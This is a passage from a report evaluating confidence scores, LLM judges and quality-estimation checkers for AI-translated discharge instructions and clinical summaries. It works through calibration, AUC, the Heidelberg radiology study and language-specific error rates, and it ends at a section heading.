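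Comparing repeated samples can reveal an omission that occurs in only some of them, such as an allergy that six of ten summaries mention, but it misses an omission that all ten share. To find a shared omission, the software has to list the source facts that the summary should keep and look for each one in the output. *Possible or Definite?* includes a measure of this type, the share of hedged source claims that the rewritten text keeps at all. That measure describes how a model performs on a benchmark and does not give each new summary a confidence score.

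Long texts cause a different problem. Two full-page summaries of the same hospital stay nearly always differ in some detail, so neither follows from the other. Under the strict grouping rule, ten summaries would form ten groups, and the entropy would be at its maximum of 2.30 nats whether the summaries were good or bad.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by splitting a long text into single factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the software computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the claim. On 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 little-known people, this method identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. It requires considerable computation, since a discharge instruction with 20 claims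 and two questions per claim would need 120 extra answers. The method also still begins with the claims in the output, so the model writes no question about the missing allergy.

Other work on semantic entropy has covered only short answers. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), which proposes a refinement, leaves output of several sentences to future research. It mentions scoring each sentence and combining the results into one number, but calls this naive. The blood-thinner example in the previous section shows why, since 19 good sentences lifted the document's average above the cut-off. *Reverse Probing* (2026) concludes that software should mark the doubtful words instead of scoring the paragraph, because unsupported content in clinical summaries is rare but crucial. A hospital would still need to apply one of the rules described earlier to the document as a whole.

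### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge confidence scores by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks wrong answers below right ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

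ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

A confidence score can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 90%, its calibration error is zero, but its AUC is 0.5 and the score can't help a hospital choose which answers to review. Another model might give every right answer a confidence of 99% and every wrong answer 98%. Its calibration is poor, but a hospital could find every error by reviewing the answers at 98%.

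The first premise needs discrimination, meaning that correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy, matters more once a hospital wants to promise a certain error rate for a band, and it is much easier to repair. A statistician can use a sample of checked answers to map the stated numbers to observed accuracy. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, point out that rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot improve what a hospital gets from a cut-off, because the same answers end up above it.

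Studies of medical models often report only calibration. Boie and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, with 100 from every one of 20 specialties. Average calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. By specialty, it ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty and accuracy near 90%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of at least 0.02 by chance, so the result for skin is close to the best this test can show.

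Boie and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that a calibration error of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one of ten decisions. A model that is right 98% of the time and always gives a confidence of 88% has a calibration error of 0.10, but it is wrong in one case out of 50. The study reports no AUC, so a hospital cannot tell from it whether the wrong answers had lower confidence scores than the right ones.

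### How well the scores rank medical answers

Farquhar and colleagues compared several scores on five sets of questions, one of them from the life sciences. They used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, all now several generations old. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Grouping answers by meaning helped quite a lot, but in about a fifth of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one still scored as more certain.

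Bentegeac and colleagues compared how well token probability and stated confidence predicted whether a model's answer was right, using 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Every model's stated confidence was high almost regardless of whether its answer was right. The AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o (the abstract gives 0.52 to 0.68). The probability of the answer letter had a higher AUC for every model and reached 0.87 for GPT-4o.

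GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. Its published rates imply that, at the best cut-off for token probability, a reviewer would read about 28% of the answers and see 87% of the wrong ones. Using stated confidence, the reviewer would read about 38% and see only 74% of the wrong ones. The researchers picked both cut-offs after seeing the results, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results. Even so, token probability met the first premise's requirement for a score.

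Token probability also ranked answers better in the more accurate models, which gives some reason to expect it to do better in current ones. It did much worse for small models on questions from mainland China, with an AUC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini. The exam suits token probability unusually well because the model's whole decision is in one token, the answer's letter, while a discharge instruction has no single token that contains the decision.

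Stated confidence also did poorly in a harder test. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues showed eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, 3,888 slices from brain scans and asked whether each showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. They looked for a confidence cut-off above which the models were reliable. On the 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no cut-off for any model brought the error rate down to 5%. With an error limit of 10%, the best cut-off kept 24.4% of the slices for Google's Gemma-4-12B and no more than 2.5% for any other model.

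Gemma's averages show why. Its stated confidence averaged 0.97 when it reported a tumour and about 0.91 when it reported none, whether it was right or wrong. So the number mostly reflected which answer the model had given, which a reader could already see. The models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers took the correct answers from tumour outlines instead of having a radiologist read each slice. But when they restricted the test to large lesions and clearly separate negatives, they still found no usable cut-off at 5% for any of the four models they checked.

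The most favourable result comes from epilepsy care in Uganda. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model read clinic notes and predict which anti-seizure drugs the physician prescribed. The system learned from 50 patients, revising its own instructions after each batch of mistakes. The researchers kept the five sets of instructions that did best on a further 20 patients and ran each new case under all five. Each run proposed three ranked drug combinations, and the confidence in a combination depended on how many runs proposed it and how high they ranked it. This is a form of self-consistency in which the variation comes from different instructions instead of random sampling.

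| Cases kept | Match with physician, first group | Match with physician, second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

A specialist who reviewed only the less confident half would see about 83% of the mismatches in the first group of patients and 90% in the second. The second result is more impressive because the system had learned only from patients in the first group, and the second group's clinics kept their notes in a different format.

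Rajesh and colleagues chose the cut-offs afterwards and say that the score is not ready for use in a clinic. A match means that the system named the same drugs as the physician, regardless of dose, and those drugs may not have been the best choice. Some of the ranking may also come from separating simple cases from complicated ones, which a clinic could do without a confidence score by counting each patient's drugs. At first visits in the second group, one of the system's three suggestions matched for 87% of patients on a single drug but only 40% of patients on several.

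### From answers to pages of prose

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a label or a short answer. The same is true of other recent systems that use confidence to decide what to hand over. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) had language models judge from a short description whether a lung nodule was malignant, and adjusted their stated confidence using a separate set of cases. The language model settled 76.5% of cases and the rest went to an image-reading model, so no human reviewer was involved. The reported AUC of 0.92 measures how well the system distinguished malignant nodules from benign ones, not how well confidence identified its mistakes. In *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026), a small classifier instead passes 7% of sentences about possible drug reactions to a language model, so the uncertainty that triggers the hand-over is the classifier's.

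A single confidence score can cover a label, which is right or wrong as a whole, but not a discharge instruction, which can be partly right. Tang and Chen (2026) explain in *OmniMed-Jev* that the probability of a string of text differs from the probability that the decision it expresses is right. They trained a model to spread its probability over a fixed list of possible answers. On chest X-ray findings, its calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.30 for a similar model that answered in text. They left out free-form reports because open-ended text has no fixed list of alternatives to score.

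Results already look weaker when the model composes a phrase as its answer. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* tested whether perplexity separates a language model's correct diagnoses of published cases from its incorrect ones. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43 and incorrect ones 133, but the groups overlapped heavily and the AUC was 0.666. The models and tasks differ too much to compare this directly with the 0.87 on exam letters. Still, a diagnosis can have high perplexity simply because the disease has a rare name, and wording has many more chances to affect the score of a whole page.

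The first premise has fair support where the output is a single answer and the score comes from token probabilities or repeated runs, but little where the chatbot states its own confidence as a percentage. For whole translations and summaries, the premise rests mostly on extrapolation. A hospital could rely less on extrapolation by having software extract the drug, dose, timing and warning signs from each discharge instruction and score each item as a short answer. The scores would then be closer to those researchers have tested, and a low score would point to a particular line. The software would not score errors elsewhere in the text, and it would miss any warning the model had left out unless it took its list of items from the English original.

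## Scores from a separate checker, and whether they find faulty text

A hospital can also get its confidence score from a second system that reads the finished text. If this checker reads the source too, it may catch an omission that the writing model's token probabilities cannot reveal, such as an allergy left out of a summary. The checker works even when a provider hides those probabilities, and it can score a whole translation as easily as a short answer. The errors it finds depend on what its developers trained or instructed it to look for.

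### How the checkers work

The oldest automatic scores for machine translation need a correct translation for comparison. The best known, BLEU, calculates the share of single words in the machine's output that also occur in the correct translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and penalises output that is too short. Researchers still use BLEU widely, but a hospital cannot use it to check a new discharge instruction, because a hospital that had a correct translation would give that to the patient.

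Yanjun Gao, an informatics researcher at the University of Colorado Anschutz, points out that a translation that changes "take with food" to "do not take with food" may still get an acceptable score because so many words overlap (quoted in Lammert, 2026, *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*). The table compares a dangerous version and a harmless version of the correct instruction "Take one tablet with food every morning for ten days", ignoring capitals and punctuation.

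| Output | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take one tablet with food every morning for ten days | 10 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 0.81 |
| Each morning, take a tablet with food for ten days | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The reversed instruction scores very well. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L* (Vashisht, Ward and Muehlhausen, 2026) describes BLEU scores above 0.5 as generally a sign of high quality. The safe paraphrase scores zero on the basic form of BLEU because no run of four words matches.

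Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it to a correct one. Developers collect source texts, machine translations of them and people's ratings of those translations. A neural network converts each source and its translation into lists of numbers and combines them into a single output. Training adjusts the network to bring its outputs as close as possible to the human ratings. The trained network can then predict a rating for a source and translation that nobody has rated. COMET-QE, which scored the epilepsy sentence for Mehandru and colleagues, is this type of model.

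A simpler check uses embedding models instead of ratings. These models convert texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* used them to evaluate translations from French into English. The score is the cosine of the angle between the source's list and the translation's list. The researchers used three separately trained embedding models to reduce shared biases, and asked four clinicians to evaluate a sample. Lammert's article warns that general-purpose embedding models may have difficulty distinguishing "daily" from "twice daily". Text that the translator left in English is another risk, because it matches an English source perfectly. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) raises the possibility that leftover English explains the high scores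 for languages with little training data.

A language model can act as the judge without additional training. A developer prompts it with the source, the translation and grading instructions, and it returns a grade. The developer can request a single mark or answers to a list of questions. But the grade is generated text, like the confidence percentages that chatbots give for their own answers, so it needs the same testing.

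An edit predictor learns from corrections instead of ratings. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, built one for radiology reports at Heidelberg University Hospital. Their software split each German report and its English translation into overlapping windows of 16 tokens and converted each matching pair of windows into numbers. A small neural network learned from these numbers to predict whether a radiologist would edit the English. It gives a probability for each window, so the software can highlight a phrase for a reviewer instead of only scoring the whole report.

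### What average ratings teach a checker

Training on ratings makes a model good at predicting typical quality. Developers usually adjust the network to minimise the total squared gap between its predictions and the ratings:

Σ (predicted rating − human rating)²

Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 translations that people rated from 1 to 5, and its predictions for ordinary translations are off by about 0.7 points. Five of the translations contain a reversed instruction. People rated these five a 2, but the network predicts 4.5 because the text reads smoothly. The 995 ordinary translations add about 488 to the total squared error, and the five dangerous ones add about 31. Learning to spot every reversed instruction would reduce the total by only 6%. The network could achieve about the same reduction by cutting its error on ordinary translations from 0.70 to 0.68 points, perhaps by getting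 slightly better at judging clumsy phrasing.

Raters may also give dangerous errors fairly good marks. On a five-point accuracy scale in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), a translation gets three points if its major terms are generally correct but some errors may cause partial misunderstanding. A translation that occasionally uses outdated terms also gets three points. Instructions with one reversed line could therefore get the same mark as instructions with old-fashioned vocabulary, and a model trained on those marks would not learn from them to treat the two differently.

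Averaging over a document or a whole test hides such errors further. Vashisht and colleagues measured this on the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire about health-related quality of life. They had Google Translate, GPT-4.1, Amazon Translate and DeepL translate its 43 texts into Danish, Dutch, French, German and Spanish, then compared the results with the official human translations. On one of their measures, a version of COMET that uses a correct translation, the median score was between 0.85 and 0.95 for every service in every language.

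Some individual lines scored far lower. Google translated the heading "Self-care", which covers washing and dressing, into French as "soins auto-administrés", or medical treatment that patients give themselves. That line scored 0.398, while Google's median for French was 0.905. A line in DeepL's Dutch version scored 0.419 because it used "depressie", a psychiatric disorder, where the official version has a word for gloom. A researcher who looked only at the medians would have seen no problem with either service.

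In these cases the line-by-line scores did point to questionable wording, but they were calculated using the official translation. They also flagged the buttons "Previous" and "Next", which are hard to translate without seeing the screen. Vashisht and colleagues had no independent raters judge the lines, so the share of low scores that reflected real errors is unknown. Their outlier counts don't help, because they defined an outlier as a score in the bottom 5% for its group, which produces outliers however good the translations are. COMET flagged 60, exactly three for each of the 20 combinations of language and service.

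### The Heidelberg test

Seibold and colleagues tested several checkers against radiologists who read the same translations. They had DeepL translate 310 German reports into English with its default settings. The reports were from June and July 2025, covered ten types of imaging and ranged from 34 to 1,529 words. Eight radiologists compared translations with the German, rated each from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and corrected any wording they thought needed it. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each read 35 more that none of the others read, which gave 520 ratings.

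Of these ratings, 65.2% were good or excellent and 11.2% poor or unusable. Some errors were serious. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", a term for increased hardening of tissue such as bone, as "multiple sclerosis". It also moved a finding from a joint within a finger or toe to the joint where a toe meets the foot, and translated white matter changes in the brain as "medullary" changes. A clinician who reads only the English has no obvious reason to doubt these translations.

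The researchers then tested whether automated scores could identify which of the 30 shared reports needed review. They counted a report as needing review if at least one of the eight readers had rated it poor or unusable, and 18 reports met this criterion. They tried COMET-QE, two language-model judges (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1) and three scores, including BLEU, that compared DeepL's text with the radiologists' corrected versions. The AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, and none was reliably better than chance, even for the three scores that used the radiologists' corrections, which a hospital would not have for a new report.

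Under a stricter definition, a report needed review only if at least two readers had rated it poor or unusable, and eight reports met this definition. Claude Sonnet 4 now reached an AUC of 0.79 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.77, while the older metrics stayed at 0.64 or below. With so few reports, the results for the two judges are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 0.60 to 0.96, so it could be only slightly better than chance or close to perfect. Both judges are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

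The hospital from the start of the report has 100 translations a day, ten of them faulty, and time to review eight. If the scores of faulty and sound texts follow bell curves of equal width, the eight lowest-scoring texts would include fewer than two faulty ones at an AUC of 0.65 and about three at 0.79. Eight texts picked at random would include 0.8 on average. The example assumed that four of the eight reviewed texts would be faulty, which requires an AUC of about 0.85. No checker of whole reports reached that in Heidelberg, although the upper ends of both judges' intervals lie above it.

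The sample is small and comes from one hospital and one pair of languages that both have plenty of training text. Six of the eight readers were residents, and the group averaged three years' experience in radiology. They described their own English as professional but took no test. The readers rated the quality of the translations, and nobody checked whether the errors would have changed a patient's care.

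### Why ratings make a poor target

The eight radiologists barely agreed on the ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.078. The intraclass correlation, a related measure, was 0.096, so only about a tenth of the variation in ratings came from differences between reports. The rest came from some readers being stricter than others and from disagreements about particular reports.

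This disagreement also undermines the test of the checkers. About 11% of all ratings were poor or unusable. If those low ratings had been spread at random, a report with eight readers would have had a 61% chance of getting at least one. About 18 of the 30 reports would then have counted as needing review, which is the number the researchers found. About seven would have received two or more low ratings, and eight did. The labels were therefore very noisy, and a checker that was good at finding mistranslations could still have failed the test.

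Ratings like these limit the correlation that any score trained on them can reach. A checker that perfectly captured the quality that readers agree on would have a correlation of only about 0.31 (the square root of 0.096) with one radiologist's ratings, and about 0.68 with the average of eight readers' ratings. Claude Sonnet 4's grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the average rating, which looks reasonable against a maximum of 0.68, though the comparison is rough because Claude's figure is based on ranks. COMET-QE's correlation was 0.35, the lowest of the four checkers that needed no corrected version, and was not clearly different from zero.

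More data can partly solve the problem. With enough training texts, the differences between strict and lenient readers average out, and the network learns the average opinion. But that opinion still combines judgments of style with judgments of danger. A hospital that wants to test the checker on its own texts also needs several readers for each text.

Ratings of clinical summaries have the same weakness. In *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024), clinicians rated real and AI-written summaries. They agreed on the acceptability of the real ones less often than chance would predict, although their average marks on every measure were above 4. The clinicians were British but were rating American summaries, which may explain some of the disagreement. A checker trained on such marks would learn to rate nearly every summary highly.

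Corrections looked much more consistent in Heidelberg. When Seibold and colleagues compared the readers' corrected versions, the average BLEU score was 83 out of 100. They conclude that experts agree more on what wording to change than on how bad a translation is. Their readers often corrected the same error, sometimes in different words.

The figure of 83 overstates the agreement, however, because all eight readers started from the same DeepL text, and any words they left alone count as a match. Suppose two readers each change 5% of the words, at scattered places, and never change the same word. Their versions still share 90% of their words, and the BLEU between them is about 77. So readers could score in the low 80s while agreeing little on what was wrong.

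The edit predictor provides better evidence that corrections reflect more than personal taste. The researchers trained it on the 280 reports that only one radiologist had corrected and tested it on the 30 shared reports. If each reader had corrected only according to taste, it could not have predicted which passages most of the eight readers would change.

Where people edit is more informative than how much they edit. *HealMed* had experts rate and revise machine translations of medical text in eight languages. Experts rated the German and Thai translations relatively highly but edited them more, changing 9.1% of the words in Thai. The Swahili translations got the lowest ratings but fewer changes. Different experts worked on each language, and they may have had different thresholds for making a correction. In Heidelberg, the average amount of editing also didn't predict which reports had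 poor ratings. A reader may change twenty words in one report for style, but only one word in another to correct the diagnosis.

### Predicting which passages need a correction

The Heidelberg edit predictor had an AUC of 0.73 for passages that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed, and 0.75 for passages that at least four had changed. Both values are moderate, but the predictor helps locate problems within a report, which a grade for the whole report cannot do.

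Before training the checker on real corrections, the researchers trained it on translations they had corrupted by swapping left and right, changing numbers, altering negations and replacing terms. They also paired German passages with unrelated text or text that was still in German. This directly addresses the "take with food" problem, since developers can produce as many reversed instructions as they like instead of waiting for raters to find one. Training on corrupted translations raised the AUC for passages that six or more readers had changed from 0.68 to 0.71, and further changes brought it to 0.73.

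The AUC combines every kind of edit, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many reversed negations or left-right errors the predictor would catch. In a separate analysis of errors by several translation systems, Seibold and colleagues found that left-right and negation errors were less common than errors in abbreviations, terms and anatomy. The AUC may therefore depend mostly on terminology. Experts can also edit purely for style, and a predictor that learns from edits will mark those passages too.

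The confidence intervals around the passage results are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated the 601 test passages as independent. The passages overlap by half and come from only 30 reports. If one radiologist's report is full of unusual abbreviations, many of its passages will be easy or hard for the same reason. The predictor is still a research tool, and nobody has yet measured whether highlighting passages saves reviewers time or leads them to miss more errors in unhighlighted text.

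The predictor did less well when the researchers used it to score whole reports. They scored each report by the share of its passages above a cut-off. This score's correlation with the average quality rating was not statistically significant. Its correlation with the number of readers who had made corrections was 0.49, the same strength as for Claude Sonnet 4's grades. The predictor would give a hospital little advantage over a general-purpose language model in deciding which reports to open, but it could help the reviewer once a report is open.

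### Language models as judges

William Mundo and colleagues at the University of Colorado Anschutz tested a language-model judge on Spanish discharge instructions. Their abstract appears in AMIA's *Equity, Access, and Digital Inclusion* (2026), the programme of a May conference session. They took English instructions from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, and had language models translate them into Spanish and then back into English. Automated metrics compared the back-translated English with the original. Separately, a language model graded the translations on seven aspects, including accuracy, fluency and terminology.

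The judge's average grades were between 4.87 and 4.99 on a six-point scale. A bilingual clinician passed 19 of 20 sample translations, and a second clinician graded them on the same aspects as the judge. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

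Kappa was 0.64 for local conventions but only 0.27 for accuracy and 0.24 for fluency. The low value for accuracy is a warning because accuracy matters most for safety, but 20 texts with nearly identical grades are a poor test of agreement. If two raters each give 18 of 20 texts the top grade and mark down a different two, they agree on 80% of the texts. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is slightly negative. Only one translation failed, which is too few to show whether the judge can find failures.

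Lammert's article on the same study makes the stronger claim that automated metrics frequently missed mistranslated medication instructions, negation errors, and the omission of warnings about when to return. The abstract doesn't count such errors, and with a pass rate of 19 in 20, the sample probably had few of them. Gao's sentence about food illustrates what the metrics could miss. The study supports caution about automated scores more than any particular estimate of how often they fail.

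Adding judges may not help. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests language models that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, used a panel of three judges from different developers and took the majority verdict. The panel agreed with physicians no better than a single judge did, so the researchers went back to one. Voting removes only errors that differ from judge to judge, so a misreading shared by all three remains.

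The question a developer asks the judge seems to matter more. *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, compared a judge with experts on how well answers communicated (tone, clarity and whether an answer was alarming). The judge and the experts agreed little more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.045, and the experts also agreed poorly with each other. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) used narrow checklist items on tasks that involve a doctor, a patient and a health record. A judge based on GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict as trained annotators on 3,685 of 3,864 items, or 95%. On items about hallucination and safety, agreement was 96% in English and 95% in Chinese.

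These are different tasks, and the 95% is raw agreement, which can be high because most answers pass. All the answers came from a single model, GLM-5. Still, the contrast fits the pattern in Heidelberg, where people disagreed about overall grades but often corrected the same words. A hospital that uses a judge would probably do better to have it check whether the dose, the side of the body and each warning match the source than to have it give a mark out of five. The same approach could work for AI-written visit summaries, with the clinician's note as the source, but none of these studies tested a judge on summaries already in use at a clinic.

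### Choosing a system and sorting its output

Automated scores are more useful for comparing translation systems than for sorting one system's output. Seibold and colleagues also scored 51 translation systems and settings against the radiologists' corrected reports, and the ranking was almost identical whichever radiologist's corrections they used. Averaging scores over many texts largely cancels out the random errors in individual scores, while a real difference between systems remains. A reviewer deciding about one patient's report has only a single score, with its full error.

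Such rankings can still be biased. GPT-5.1 scored highest in Heidelberg, with a BLEU of 61.5, but the corrected reports were edited DeepL translations, so a system whose style resembled DeepL's had an advantage. Averaging over more reports does not remove this bias.

Several groups use or recommend automated scores for choosing or monitoring software, alongside human review. *MATRI* used its judge mainly to compare versions during development and relied on clinicians for the final assessment of safety. Mundo told Lammert that health systems should use automated metrics to select a model and have people review high-risk content. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes frequent monitoring with automated metrics, while a hospital's translators regularly grade a sample by hand. None of the three relies on a score to decide that a particular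 patient's text can go unread, which confidence tiers require.

### Training on the errors themselves

Another option is to train a checker on texts that people have labelled for clinically important errors. *Predicting Risks of Machine Translations of Public Health Resources* (Xie, Ji and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. The researchers compared Google's Chinese translations of 185 World Health Organization articles on infectious diseases with human ones, then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict from the English alone, before translation, whether the Chinese would contain a serious or confusing error.

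On 56 test articles, the classifier had an AUC of 0.76. It flagged 23 of the 26 articles with translation problems and 10 of the 30 without, so a translator would have read 33 of the 56. The researchers chose its eight features partly by hand after studying the errors, and the test was small, so the result may overstate the classifier's accuracy. The test also used Google Translate as it was in 2021. The classifier doesn't use the translation as input, so it gives a good and a bad translation of the same article the same score, much as a consequence tier does.

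Most of the mistranslations involved ordinary words with several meanings, such as "delivery", "onset" and "culling". A reviewer who looks for danger only in technical language, which the federal rule singles out, could miss these. The number of long sentences was almost useless as a predictor, with an AUC of 0.53. The two bilingual translators who labelled the errors agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. Xie and colleagues had asked them only whether a difference from the human translation was clinically significant, which is a narrower question than the Heidelberg radiologists faced.

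*MedErrBench* (2026) tests whether current language models can find errors in medical text. Each passage is either correct or contains one error, such as a wrong diagnosis, treatment or organism, which the model has to detect, locate and correct. When the researchers translated their Chinese passages into English and Arabic, most models did worse, especially in Arabic. Faults in the translations may explain some of the drop. This type of checker looks for medically wrong statements without comparing the text to a source. It could question a drug that doesn't suit the diagnosis, but it couldn't detect that a translation had changed one plausible dose to another.

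Serious errors are rare, at least for Spanish, which makes all these checkers hard to train and test. In *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), emergency patients received discharge instructions translated by Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a Spanish-speaking physician checked each translation within 24 hours. The physician found one clinically significant error in 43 translations, an ambiguous rendering of "driving". At that rate, experts would need to read about 1,300 translations for a hospital to collect 30 errors for testing a checker. If the checker caught 24 of the 30, its long-run catch rate could still be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

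## From scores to bands: cut-offs, error rates and changes of language

A score saves reading time only once a hospital picks a cut-off and stops reading the texts on the safe side of it. That step is justified only if a band's measured error rate holds for later texts and the errors in the unread texts are acceptable (premises 2 and 3 of the argument for confidence tiers).

### Review load and escaped errors

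A cut-off has a sensitivity, *s*, which is the share of faulty texts it sends to review, and a false-alarm rate, *f*, which is the share of sound texts it sends to review. A stricter cut-off raises both. If *p* is the share of all texts that are faulty, the error rate among the unread texts is:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top line counts the faulty texts that nobody reads, and the bottom line adds the sound texts that nobody reads.

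The illustrative example below uses an AUC of 0.73, the value the Heidelberg edit predictor reached for the most widely corrected passages. It assumes that the scores of faulty and sound sections follow two normal curves of equal width, and that translators fix every error in what they read. Under these assumptions, a cut-off that flags 60% of faulty sections also flags 27% of sound ones.

Suppose a hospital translates 1,000 sections and 7% of them are faulty, which was the AI's error rate for Spanish at Seattle Children's Hospital. The cut-off sends 42 of the 70 faulty sections and 251 of the 930 sound ones to a translator, or 293 in all. The other 707 go to patients without review, and 28 of them are faulty. That is 4.0% of the unreviewed band and 40% of all faulty sections.

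Moving the cut-off traces a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of texts that the hospital releases unread, and risk is the error rate among them. The table gives six points on the curve for the same 1,000 sections.

| Sections reviewed | Coverage | Errors unread, of 70 | Risk in the unread band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% |
| 150 | 85% | 42 | 4.9% |
| 293 | 71% | 28 | 4.0% |
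| 512 | 49% | 14 | 2.9% |
| 678 | 32% | 7 | 2.2% |
| 932 | 7% | 1 | 1.0% |

The score helps most at the start of the review. The first 150 sections contain 28 errors, or 19 per hundred, compared with seven per hundred in a random sample. Between the 293rd and 512th sections, the rate falls to about six per hundred, so the translator would find slightly more errors by picking sections at random from the whole set. A hospital that wanted no more than 1% of its unread sections to contain errors would have to read 93% of all sections.

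The figures are worse for whole documents, which are what patients receive, than for single sections. If an instruction has four sections and the hospital releases it unread only when all four clear the main example's cut-off, about 25% of instructions go out unread, and about 15% of those contain an error. This calculation treats sections as independent, although errors probably cluster in difficult documents.

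### Error rates by language in Seattle

All of this depends heavily on the overall error rate, *p*, and the study by Martos and colleagues is the most useful source on how much *p* varies between languages. The hospital tested Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's neural machine translation service. The hospital's language staff had preferred it to a large language model in a small trial, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model might invent content. The study, published in September 2025, used instructions that the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024.

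The hospital also tried to improve the software by supplying its own professionally translated leaflets: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Only the Vietnamese version got better, so the study used the standard model for the other languages. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali.

The researchers divided 34 instructions into 148 sections and had both the software and professional translators translate them into four languages. Two other professional translators per language then graded the translations without being told which ones came from the software. Each grader scored both versions of about half of the sections, but not consecutively. The table gives the number of translated sections with at least one error that could affect care.

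| Language | AI, sections | Professional, sections | AI, whole instructions | Professional, whole instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
| Chinese (simplified) | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

The gaps outside Spanish are statistically significant. The professional rates, which are surprisingly high, come from the commercial translation vendor the hospital normally used. Different people graded each language, so stricter grading could explain part of the gap between, say, Spanish and Chinese. That doesn't affect the comparison of AI with professionals within a language, although graders may sometimes have recognised the software's style.

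The Spanish results may not be a true tie. The professionals and the software each had ten faulty sections out of 148, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 12%. The professionals' faulty sections were in four instructions, while the software's were spread over eight. That difference is not statistically significant, but 34 instructions are too few to rule out a real one.

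The next table applies the cut-off from the illustration to each of these error rates, again for 1,000 sections.

| Language | Sections reviewed | Errors unread | Risk in the unread band | Professional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 293 | 28 of 70 | 4.0% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 405 | 164 of 410 | 27.6% | 14% |
| Chinese | 442 | 208 of 520 | 37.2% | 20% |
| Somali | 574 | 368 of 920 | 86.3% | 13% |

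If the standard is the error rate of professional translators, premise 3 holds for Spanish. It would also hold if the hospital released every Spanish section unread, because the software's overall error rate already equals the professionals', although using the score improves on that rate. In the other three languages, the unread band's error rate is roughly two to seven times that of professional translations, and the label "high confidence" would mislead anyone who relied on it.

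At this AUC, a stricter cut-off is not a practical solution for Vietnamese, because bringing the error rate in its unread band down to the Spanish 4.0% would mean reviewing about 996 of every 1,000 sections. A better checker could help. With an AUC of 0.90 and a cut-off that catches 90% of the errors, translators would read 545 of every 1,000 Vietnamese sections, and 9% of the rest would be faulty, which is below the professional rate of 14%. No checker of whole reports reached that AUC in Heidelberg.

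### Newer systems

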